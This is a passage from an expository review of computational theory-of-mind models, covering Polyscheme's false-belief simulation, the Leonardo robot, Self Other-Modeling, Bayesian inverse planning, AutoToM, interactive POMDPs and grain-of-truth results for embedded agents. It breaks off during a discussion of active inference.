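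When Polyscheme considers a proposition in world C, it first looks for a truth value there. If it finds none, it passes down the value from the parent world, here R, so C doesn't need its own copy of everything in R. Bello and Guarini call this inheritance and compare it to imagining that Pegasus exists. Someone who imagines this still believes New York is north of Washington, because Pegasus has no bearing on that. In the same way, the system assumes by default that Sally believes whatever it believes, and has to work out only the exceptions.

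The override rule starts from the premise that P holds of the system and concludes that P does not. If both were certain, the system would be left with two irreconcilable facts. Polyscheme avoids this by weakening what C inherits from R, because it treats "I am Sally" as contrary to fact. A proposition that is certainly true in R is only very likely true in C, so counterevidence is a reason to revise it.

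### Sally's marble, line by line

Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis, in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, had already applied an earlier version of the approach to the false-belief task in 2007. Their character was called Sue, and she had left a cookie in a jar. The model relies on five background rules:

- An agent with a line of sight to an object knows where it is.
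- An object in one place is not anywhere else.
- Objects usually stay where they are.
- An agent who can see an object will usually still see it a moment later.
- An agent who wants an object and knows where it is will reach for it there.

With Sally, her marble and the 2010 override rule, the reasoning goes as follows.

| Event | World R (the system's own view) | World C (the system is Sally) |
|---|---|---|
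| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Sally is an agent. She and the system both see the marble in the basket. | Polyscheme opens C. The marble is very likely in the basket, inherited from R. |
| Sally leaves | The system still sees the marble, but Sally does not. | Self and Sally now differ in their line of sight. |
| Anne moves the marble | The system sees the marble in the box. | Without a correction, C inherits "the marble is in the box". |
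| Polyscheme applies the override | Nothing changes. | Self has no line of sight to the marble, so nothing supports the box. Objects usually stay put, so the marble is in the basket. |
| Sally comes back for the marble | The marble is in the box. | An agent who wants the marble reaches into the basket. |

The override changes what the system has seen in C, but doesn't directly change the marble's location. The model's propositions about location have no slot for an agent, so it has no "marble's location according to Sally" to correct. Once the line of sight has changed, Polyscheme has to work out the location again. If it skips the correction, it predicts, as three-year-olds do, that Sally will look in the box.

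Bello and colleagues suggest that this is what three-year-olds are doing. On their account, the children already have all five rules but have not learned to pay attention to the other person's line of sight. Polyscheme learns to do so by tracking which propositions tend to accompany its failed predictions, and it soon picks out those about lines of sight. After that, when its own line of sight conflicts with Sally's, it focuses on hers.

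A year earlier, *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition* (Bello and Cassimatis, 2006) had explained the same change differently. In that model, younger children use the object's real location and what a person has seen to predict where that person will search. Older children acquire one new rule, modify another, and begin to use alternate worlds to represent other people's minds. Both models reproduce the answers children give at each age, so we can't tell from the false-belief task alone whether children learn new rules or learn where to direct their attention.

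### A cookie, not a belief about a cookie

Bello and Cassimatis conclude that their model can pass false-belief tasks "without explicitly representing beliefs". A relation called MindOf connects Susan to a world where the cookie is in the first jar, while in R it is in the second. The model doesn't contain a proposition such as "Susan believes that the cookie is in the first jar". A child who passes the test may therefore need only the ideas of a person, a state of affairs and a connection between them, not the idea of a belief.

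The model still separates how Susan takes things to be from how they are, and MindOf records that the difference is hers. "Thinks" in the programming language memo works similarly. But Susan's world does not include beliefs as separate items that the model could describe as well founded or out of date.

Bello and Cassimatis also show that a test can look like a false-belief task but require much less. In a 1988 experiment by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, Susan has seen a marker on the kitchen table but not a second one on the living-room shelf. Children too young to pass the standard task can say where she will look for a marker. The model makes the same prediction with a single rule and no second world. Susan is right about the marker on the table, so the children don't have to represent anything that contradicts what they know.

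### Introspection with nothing to override

Bello and Guarini use the same procedure to explain how a system knows its own beliefs. To introspect, Polyscheme opens a world A in which Same(self, self, E, A) is true. Since nothing differs from itself, Polyscheme finds no differences in step 3 and has nothing to override in step 4. World A contradicts nothing in R, so Polyscheme doesn't weaken the facts that A inherits.

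This gives introspection several features that philosophers commonly attribute to it. People feel surer of their own beliefs than of other people's, and in the model, beliefs keep their full certainty in A but not in C. Introspection also seems easier, and in the model it requires no overrides. It seems direct, and inheritance involves looking something up rather than inferring it. Bello and Guarini introduced the weakening to prevent contradictions, so it counts in the theory's favour that the weakening also explains the difference in certainty. But they knew from the start which features they wanted to explain, and they offer the theory as a sketch, with no experiment that could have counted against it.

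Polyscheme treats its past self like another agent, because that self may have believed things that the present self does not. It then overrides whatever has changed. Some evidence suggests that children do something similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington used the candy-box task to ask children both what a friend would say and what they themselves had thought before the box was opened. Children who could answer one question tended to be able to answer the other, and a later review of many studies found that children of every age did almost equally well on false-belief questions about themselves and about others. However, Gopnik explains this by a theory of mind that children apply to both themselves and others, so the finding doesn't favour simulation over that explanation.

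### A correlation from four points

In 2011, Bello applied the approach to Kovács and colleagues' experiment with the ball behind the screen, in which adults seemed to respond faster if either they or an onlooking agent expected the ball. The model labels its own beliefs "selfworld" and the agent's beliefs "otherworld". Events pass from selfworld to otherworld only if the agent also saw them. Bello describes this filter as the model's version of opacity, the fact that what one agent knows can't simply be inserted into another agent's beliefs.

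The rules for action have no such filter. Either selfworld or otherworld can fill their slot for a world, so the agent's belief that the ball is behind the screen can trigger a key press just as the model's own belief can. In three of the four conditions, the agent, the model or both expect the ball to be there, and the model responds before the screen is fully down. When neither expects it, the model waits for the screen to drop and uses extra computing cycles to consider other places where the ball might be.

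The number of cycles in the four conditions had a correlation of 0.939 with people's reaction times, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, Bello used rough estimates of the reaction times and says he was not aiming for a quantitative fit. Four data points are too few to show much. If the model were unrelated to human behaviour, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur about 6% of the time. Bello's reported probability of 0.031 counts only positive correlations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.999, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. Three of the conditions are also very similar, so almost any model that is slow when nobody expects the ball would do well.

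Bello also modelled two control experiments. The correlation was 0.689 when a pile of boxes replaced the agent at the end, and 0.968 when the boxes were there throughout. According to the published cycle counts for the second experiment, the model responded slowly when it expected the ball but the agent did not. This contradicts Bello's description, so two of the labels may have been switched.

The reaction times are now doubtful evidence, because the timing of an attention check probably explains them. The 2011 model now shows only that a system can keep two sets of beliefs correctly labelled while the wrong set still affects its behaviour.

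### Leonardo and the swapped snacks

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built simulation into a robot called Leonardo. Science News' *Body In Mind* describes Leonardo as squat and furry, with a white muzzle. The robot has its own system for turning sensor readings into beliefs about objects. To model a person's beliefs, it runs the same system a second time on different data:

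*O*′ = { *P*(*o*) : *o* ∈ *O*, *V*(*o*) = 1 }

*O* is everything the robot currently observes. *V*(*o*) is 1 if the person can see item *o* and 0 if they can't. The robot estimates this from a cone in front of the person and any obstacles it can detect. *P* converts the item's position from the robot's point of view to the person's. The second belief system receives only *O*′.

In one demonstration, the robot Leonardo and a person both see where two snacks are. While the person is away, the snacks are swapped and their boxes closed. Leonardo updates its own beliefs but not its model of the person's. When the person returns, Leonardo adds to that model that the boxes are closed, but the model still has the snacks in their original places. Breazeal and colleagues point out that marking each of the robot's own beliefs as visible or invisible to the person would not be enough. The robot's belief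 about a snack changes when the snack moves, so it needs a second set of beliefs with its own memory.

Leonardo and Polyscheme make the correction at different stages. Polyscheme gives the other agent all its own beliefs and then removes those that don't fit, whereas Leonardo filters the evidence before forming the other agent's beliefs. If the system knows about an object but doesn't know whether the other agent does, Polyscheme assumes that the agent knows about it too, while Leonardo leaves it out of the agent's beliefs until the agent is in a position to see it.

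Leonardo also infers people's goals using the schemas it stores for its own tasks. Each schema links an action to the conditions it requires and the outcome it should achieve. To get cookies from a locked box, the robot works backwards from the cookies to opening the box, then to unlocking it. When it sees a person reach for the lock, it follows the same schemas forwards and infers that they want the cookies. It uses the person's beliefs to interpret the action and its own beliefs to decide how to help. If someone opens the wrong box to get a snack, the robot needs to know both where they think the snack is and where it really is.

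If several goals fit equally well, Leonardo stops at the last step it can identify unambiguously. Breazeal and colleagues recognised that in more complex settings the robot would need to assign probabilities to several possible goals at once.

### Learning to infer another player's goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied simulation to neural networks that learn to play games from rewards. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, lets an agent infer another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made the agent itself act that way. It uses one network for two purposes:

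Choosing its own move: *f*(*s*_self, *z*_self, *z*_other; *θ*)

Predicting the other's move: *f*(*s*_other, *z*_other, *z*_self; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the game from one player's position, *z*_self is the agent's goal, and *z*_other is its current estimate of the other player's goal. The agent uses the same learned network weights, *θ*, to choose its own move and to predict the other player's. To make the prediction, it swaps the two goals and the two positions. It then compares the prediction with what the other player did and adjusts *z*_other, usually ten times per step, so that the network assigns that move a higher probability. The agent uses the new estimate when choosing its next move.

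In the first of three games, two players collect coins of three colours on a grid. Each has a secret colour, and they share a reward, which is the square of the number of coins in one player's colour, plus the square for the other player's colour, minus the square for the third. If the pair collect three coins in each of their own colours, they earn 9 + 9 = 18 points. Three more coins in the third colour would reduce that to 9. Players can therefore score higher if they know their partner's colour, and agents that used Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more coins in that colour than in the third. Two other types of agent had learned to predict their partner's next move with about 50% accuracy, but did not learn to tell the partner's colour from the third.

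In the second game, players compete for ingredients that only one of them can use to finish a recipe. Agents with Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against agents without it, which won 15–20%. The Self Other-Modeling agents lost by a large margin to agents that had been told their opponent's goal. In the third game, one player must stand on a switch that holds a door open while the other walks through. Self Other-Modeling gave a smaller advantage here, partly because the agents took longer to work out their partner's goal.

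Across the three games, the agents correctly identified the other player's goal and kept that answer until the end in about 60–80% of episodes. But both players could see the whole board, so neither could have a false belief about it. The method deals with differences in goals, but not with false beliefs like Sally's. Raileanu and colleagues also say that training takes longer than with the simpler methods.

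*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method for assuming that the other player has one of a fixed list of goals, which nobody can provide in many environments. Many later systems instead learn a compact numerical summary of an opponent from data, usually by training a network to predict the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. The paper argues that the right thing to predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the next move matters, while a chess player also needs to think about later positions. The paper's system learns separate summaries that predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each one. It matched or outperformed earlier methods in tests that included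 poker and a football simulation.

This approach doesn't require the opponent to resemble the agent. But the combined summary can improve the agent's play without corresponding to anything we would recognise as a belief or a goal.

### Where the corrections come from

Bello and Guarini acknowledge that no version of simulation theory clearly explains how the simulator chooses its initial pretend beliefs. Inheritance partly solves this problem, because the simulator can start from everything it believes and look for exceptions. But the override rule doesn't find them. It applies only if Polyscheme already has the information that something is true of itself and not of Sally, which requires knowing that Sally can't see through walls and won't find out about the move in some other way.

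Bello and colleagues themselves noted in 2007 that simulation is supposed to be attractive because it requires little knowledge, but every override seems to require more. They reply that this knowledge is not specifically about minds. An agent needs to understand lines of sight and recognise other agents to find its way around the physical world, and a child who pretends one object is another already has to override some of the first object's real features. Polyscheme can also learn from its failed predictions which differences are worth checking.

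The models rely on a good deal of help from their programmers, however. In the 2006 version, the programmers blindfolded Susan instead of having her leave the room, and they supplied a rule that blindfolded people can't perceive locations. In 2011, Bello entered by hand which events the agent had seen. Differences in what people can see are also unusually easy to detect, since they depend mostly on geometry. It is much harder to tell from the outside what someone has forgotten or whom they trust, and a system that finds out has to store all those exceptions. Alvin Goldman, one of the leading defenders of simulation theory, accepts that theoretical knowledge may help to select the inputs. A system that uses simulation therefore doesn't need a theory of how people reason, but it still needs a theory of how they come to have different information.

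### When the other agent reasons differently

The override rule corrects facts, but Polyscheme uses its own reasoning to draw conclusions from them in step 5. If Sally reasons differently, the prediction may be wrong even if every fact about her is right.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols have used a similar point to argue against simulation as an account of how people read minds. In some experiments, people consistently mispredict what others will do. If they rely on a theory of mind, this is easy to explain, because the theory may be wrong. According to simulation theory, a prediction can fail only if the two people make decisions differently or if the simulator starts from the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols argue that neither is likely in these experiments. Goldman and Robert Gordon have both responded, but as simulation theorists they must attribute every such error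 to one of these two faults.

A machine's reasoning will probably differ from that of the people it deals with. Leonardo can only attribute goals that its own schemas can represent, so it cannot infer the goal of an action that has no counterpart in its repertoire. Raileanu and colleagues tested their agents with players that had learned the same games with the same rewards. Some opponents in the recipe game had a different design, which suggests the method can tolerate some differences. But Raileanu and colleagues leave it to future work to model players who are not "just like the self", such as those with other rewards or strategies.

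Bello and Guarini argue that the alternative is worse, because a mindreader without simulation would need a detailed theory of how other people draw conclusions. Using one's own reasoning is a sensible way to begin with a stranger. But when the stranger's behaviour later shows that they reason differently, Polyscheme can override more facts, but the override rule provides no way to change how it simulates their reasoning.

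### Whether self-knowledge comes first

Simulation may also seem to require that a mind know itself before it can know others, and Goldman accepts that it does. In his account, people run a simulation, identify the resulting mental state in themselves by introspection, and then attribute it to the other person.

Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, proposes that self-knowledge is more likely to have evolved out of knowledge of others than the reverse. Knowing one's own mind is difficult, as researchers find when they ask experts to explain how they think. In this account, animals first reacted to the creatures around them. Hunters then learned to predict how a bear would react, which didn't require imagining themselves as bears. Humans also benefited from knowing what others thought of them. Suppose a man with a spear approaches a woman, and she picks up an axe. If he realises that she thinks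 he is aggressive, he can lower the spear and avoid a fight. He now has a model of his own mind as she sees it, and can easily go on to think about his own mind without her.

Dix recommends that engineers follow the same order and build machines that model others, including others' models of them, before trying to build machines that model themselves. The evolutionary account is hard to test because thoughts don't fossilise. Dix also cites evidence that children don't conceptualise their own mental states before those of others. This counts against self-knowledge coming first, but doesn't show that it develops after knowledge of others.

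Whether or not the argument works against Goldman, it has less force against Polyscheme. To simulate Sally, Polyscheme must have beliefs and be able to reason with them, but it doesn't have to know that it has them. The simulation uses the belief that the marble is in the box without using the belief "I believe that the marble is in the box." Similarly, chess players who can't explain how they choose their moves can still imagine playing the other side and choose a move for it.

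Gordon has long defended simulation without introspection. He describes it as "not a transfer but a transformation", in which the simulator becomes the other person in imagination and "I" comes to refer to that person. Same(self, Sally, E, C) looks much like a formal version of this. Peter Carruthers objects that Gordon's theory makes mindreading depend on language. This is a problem because adults with severe grammatical impairments can do well on non-verbal mindreading tests. Polyscheme avoids the objection because none of its five steps requires speech. But it still needs some boundary, since the label C ensures that "reach into the basket" becomes a prediction about Sally and not an instruction to itself.

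Carruthers's own view conflicts more directly with Bello and Guarini's account of introspection. He argues that people have no direct access to their judgements and decisions. In his view, they infer what they think from their perceptions, mental images and inner speech, using the same part of the mind that interprets other people's behaviour. In one experiment, people were wrong about what had influenced their reactions, and observers who had only read a description of the situation gave the same wrong explanations. Bello and Guarini can reply that the experiment concerns the causes of people's attitudes. Polyscheme has access to its beliefs in R but not necessarily to the processes that produced them, so it too could identify its beliefs correctly while being wrong about their causes.

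The evidence from children is mixed. Nichols and Stich cite a study in which children could attribute knowledge and ignorance to themselves before they could attribute them to others, which suggests a separate mechanism for self-knowledge. Carruthers rejects that interpretation, and children's nearly identical results on false-belief questions about themselves and others count against it.

A machine can have direct access to its own stored beliefs whether or not people do, so engineers don't have to wait for psychologists to settle that question. But to simulate another agent, a machine must be able to reason or act as that agent does. In the game with the door and the switch, Raileanu and colleagues' agents had to learn to play both roles before they could use their own policy to infer what a partner in the other role was trying to do.

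## Inferring beliefs from actions by Bayes' rule

Unlike the robot Leonardo, an observer that uses Bayes' rule can weigh several goals that all fit a person's movements. It assigns a probability to every combination of belief and desire, then raises or lowers these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Researchers call this method inverse planning because planning goes from beliefs and desires to actions, while the observer reasons from actions back to beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as a model of how people make sense of each other's actions. The wider approach is called Bayesian theory of mind.

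For a single action, the rule is:

Pr(*b*, *d* | *a*) = Pr(*a* | *b*, *d*) × Pr(*b*, *d*) ÷ Pr(*a*)

Here *b* is a belief the agent might hold, *d* is a desire it might have, and *a* is its action. The prior, Pr(*b*, *d*), is the probability of that belief and desire before the agent acted. The likelihood, Pr(*a* | *b*, *d*), is the probability that an agent with that belief and desire would take the action. The observer estimates the likelihood by assuming that agents are roughly rational and usually do what they expect will get them what they want. Dividing by Pr(*a*), the overall probability of the action, makes the results add up to 1. The left-hand side, the posterior, is the probability of the belief and desire given the action.

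### Sally walks to the basket

Suppose an observer doesn't know where Sally thinks the marble is, so it gives "basket" and "box" a probability of 0.5 each. It puts the chance that she wants the marble at 0.8. If she wants it, she will walk to the place where she believes it is with probability 0.9, allowing for an occasional slip. If she doesn't, she is equally likely to walk to either place. The observer then sees Sally walk to the basket.

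| Sally believes | Wants the marble | Prior | Chance of walking to the basket | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Yes | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Basket | No | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Box | Yes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Box | No | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.5, so the observer divides each by 0.5. The two "basket" rows then add up to 0.82, which is the probability that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

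This calculation doesn't use the marble's real location. An observer who knows that the marble is in the box gets the same answer and doesn't have to override its own belief, because that belief and Sally's are separate quantities from the start. The observer can still make an egocentric error in the prior, for instance by assuming that Sally probably knows whatever it knows.

The observer's conclusions about Sally's belief and desire depend on each other. If it later learns that she did want the marble, the probability of "basket" rises to 0.9. If it learns that she didn't, the probability falls back to 0.5, because where she walked didn't depend on where she thinks the marble is.

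Now suppose the observer saw Sally leave before Anne moved the marble, and so starts with a probability of 0.95 that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. This time Sally walks to the box. The probability that she believes it is in the basket falls only to 0.81, while the probability that she doesn't want the marble rises from 0.2 to 0.47. The most likely explanation is that she is wrong about where the marble is and is going to the box for some other reason.

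### The student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the main test of whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there was none in the scene.

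The researchers' model extends the rule to cover what the student can see:

Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior over the student's initial belief *B*₀, his desires *D* and the situation *S*, which includes where he and the trucks are. Pr(*P* | *S*) is the probability of his percept *P* in that situation, calculated from his lines of sight. Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) describes how the percept changes his belief to *B*₁, and *B* stands for both beliefs together. Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) is the probability that he takes action *A*, assuming that each step slightly reduces his reward and that he usually but not always picks the best option. The candidate desires and initial beliefs come from a fixed grid, and all start out about equally probable.

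Participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, with 19 scenarios, they could not see where three food carts stood and had to infer the locations from the path of someone looking for his favourite. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
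|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion model, which does not represent beliefs or desires, matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model did. But it needed ten weights fitted to the data in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, and it did much worse on desires and cart locations. The main evidence for the full model is therefore the range of judgements it covers.

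The figure of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because the 73 scenarios fell into seven broad types, and within a type the model's predictions had no reliable relation to people's ratings of desire. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did, so the experiment doesn't show how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense.

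In the second experiment, participants learned about the world by reasoning about someone else's mind. The situation *S* is one of the unknowns on the left of the formula, so an observer who can't see the carts can infer where they are from the behaviour of an agent who can. The formula represents the agent's belief separately from the observer's, but the observer can still learn from what the agent believes.

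The weak point of inverse planning is its assumption that people act rationally. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that people have limited information, cognitive capacity and time, and that existing frameworks don't account for these limits properly. Neural networks trained on behaviour might learn people's irrational habits without anyone describing them, but they need a lot of data. One such network, ToMnet, used 32 million examples to learn to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. To see that many examples by six months, an infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

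### Hypotheses from a language model

With three trucks and two parking spots, a programmer can list every belief the student might have, but nobody can write such a list in advance for an ordinary story. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the events in the story, select the relevant mental states, propose a few candidate values for each and estimate the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, which the system then applies.

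AutoToM begins with the smallest model that could answer the question and scores it:

*U* = −*H* − *α* × (number of mental variables)

*H* is the entropy of the answer, which measures the system's uncertainty, and *α* is a small penalty for complexity. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another mental variable or includes earlier parts of the story.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its initial model contained the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. It gave a probability of 0.50 that she did, for a score of −0.733. This was below the threshold of −0.693, so the system added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she thinks are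 damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

The score rises as the system becomes more certain of an answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693, so with such a small complexity penalty, the system can stop as soon as it considers one answer roughly twice as likely as the other. If the language model has supplied bad probabilities, AutoToM may stop searching with the wrong answer.

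Even so, AutoToM answered 80.93% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, on its own. Versions with models specified by hand for each benchmark reached 82.68%, so choosing the variables automatically lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on MMToM-QA, which combines video with long texts (75.50% against 44.00%), and smallest on the open-ended stories of BigToM (86.92% against 82.42%). On Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, AutoToM scored 72.50% and GPT-4o 50.00%. Much stronger language models have appeared since, and these figures don't show how much the Bayesian part would improve their results.

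Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and overlooks mental variables that matter. It also has to call the language model many times for each question.

In Chandra and colleagues' system, which reasoned about Travis's plane ticket, memo supplies the assumptions about minds. In AutoToM, the language model estimates how likely a person with a given belief and goal is to act in a given way, which puts much of the knowledge about minds in the component that is hardest to inspect.

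### When each agent models the other

Sally's walk to the basket didn't depend on what she thought about the observer. Suppose instead that Anne hides the marble and wins if Sally looks in the wrong place. Anne has to predict where Sally will look, which depends on where Sally expects Anne to hide it, which depends on where Sally thinks Anne expects her to look. Each player's prediction depends on the other's, so neither can finish first.

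The interactive partially observable Markov decision process cuts off this regress. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process describes an agent that acts without seeing everything. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and their effects, what the agent may observe, and the rewards. In the standard example, a tiger is behind one door and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. One growl makes it 85% sure, and two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

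A second player can spoil this reasoning by opening a door between the two growls, because the tiger may then have moved. An ordinary decision process can treat the other player only as random noise. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead make the other player part of the state of the world. Their agent has beliefs about combinations of a physical state and a model of the other player, and the model can include that player's own beliefs.

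If those beliefs concern the first agent in turn, the nesting never ends, and no computer can find the exact solution. Practical versions therefore number the levels, as *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) sets out:

*IS*(*i*, 0) = *S*

*IS*(*i*, *l*) = *S* × *M*(*j*, *l* − 1)

*IS*(*i*, *l*) is the set of things agent *i* has beliefs about at level *l*. At level 0, the set includes only the physical states *S*. At every higher level, it also includes the possible models *M* of agent *j* at the level below. The observer in the food-truck experiments is at level 1 and the student is at level 0.

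Even with the cut-off, the method takes a lot of computation. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), memory use and the work of updating beliefs grow exponentially, and a leading method of the time gave good results with five agents in total on problems with no special structure to exploit.

The cut-off also causes agents to underestimate others that reason as deeply as they do. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), which uses a similar hierarchy, an agent at any level above 0 plans as if the other agent reasons only at lower levels. When two level-2 agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other reasons at a lower level. Neither can discover the mistake by observing the other, because it doesn't consider the possibility of a level-2 opponent.

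### A grain of truth

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. An observer's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give a probability above zero to the actual state of affairs, including how the other agents behave. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players who meet this condition in a repeated game come to predict each other accurately. Their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

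The condition is hard to satisfy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, using an example with two players. Each player has a list of strategies the other might follow and works out the best response to that list. Suppose player 1's best response isn't on player 2's list. An engineer can add it, but player 2 then has different expectations and may choose a new best response, which may be missing from player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's strategy, and the problem starts again. A solution requires each player's list to already contain the best response the other player works out from their own list.

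Simply making the list enormous doesn't help. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. But no program can carry out AIXI's reasoning, so the list doesn't include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids this problem with a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can query that same oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. At that probability, either answer is allowed. With such an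 oracle, one can define a set of environments that includes those containing other Bayesian agents of equal power.

A later version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the right answers by repeatedly revising its output, though it may never be possible to determine whether a revision is the last.

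### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans and colleagues take self-prediction further. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as coming from outside. Their "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. A single predictive model, *ρ*, therefore forecasts both its next action and what it will observe afterwards:

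*ρ*(*action* | *history*) and *ρ*(*observation* | *history*, *action*)

The agent also updates on its own actions. After cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it is the sort of agent that cooperates. If those universes tend to contain other cooperators, it expects more cooperation from others.

An agent's belief about whether another player will choose as it does affects how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who thinks the other's choice has no connection with their own does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. The expected payoff is 3*p* for cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) for defecting. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71, as it is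 against an exact copy, where *p* is 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that a copy will make the same choice is a good reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues use a form of evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about its situation. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, whereas an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world. A causal theorist can agree that the copy will make the same choice and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, so the mathematics doesn't settle the disagreement.

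Their main result on prediction is that an agent's predictions about its own actions and everyone else's converge on the true probabilities if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. This condition holds when, for some constant *C* above zero, *ρ* gives every possible history at least *C* times its true probability. The proof uses a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, and it doesn't require the other agents to stop learning or changing. Meulemans and colleagues then use reflective oracles, and a related device of their own, to construct sets of universes that satisfy the condition. They describe the result as "infinite-order theory of mind", because each agent's predictions are consistent with the others' predictions about it at every depth of nesting.

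Convergence applies only to what actually happens, not to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It therefore never departs from that behaviour and never finds out that it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make any fixed strategy look best. Their agents therefore settle into behaviour that is optimal given their beliefs, and that behaviour may or may not include cooperation.

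The agents are also impossible to build, because they are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a kind of "precomputed consistency", since the oracle's answers are already consistent with one another before the agents interact. They expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, would probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

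The agent models itself and others together, but it still has a privileged index of the kind that Perry's shopper needed. Each history lists the actions and observations of one particular agent, and the agent's decisions fill in only its own actions. It gives up the assumption that knowledge about itself reveals nothing about others. Like a system that simulates others, it expects them to resemble itself, but it learns from evidence how closely they do.

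### Two birds with one song

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. A brain can change its expectations to fit what it senses, or it can act so that what it senses fits its expectations. In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) apply this theory to the infinite regress that seems to arise when one brain has to model a second brain that is modelling the first. They argue that the regress disappears if the two brains are similar and each treats the sensations caused by itself and by the other as generated in the same way. Each brain then needs only one model, which predicts what comes next whichever of them produces it.

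One simulation of this used two artificial songbirds. Each bird's model of the song has two layers, a slow process that changes over seconds and a fast one that it controls, which produces individual chirps. Both processes are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon grow large. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* confirms that the two birds' models are identical.

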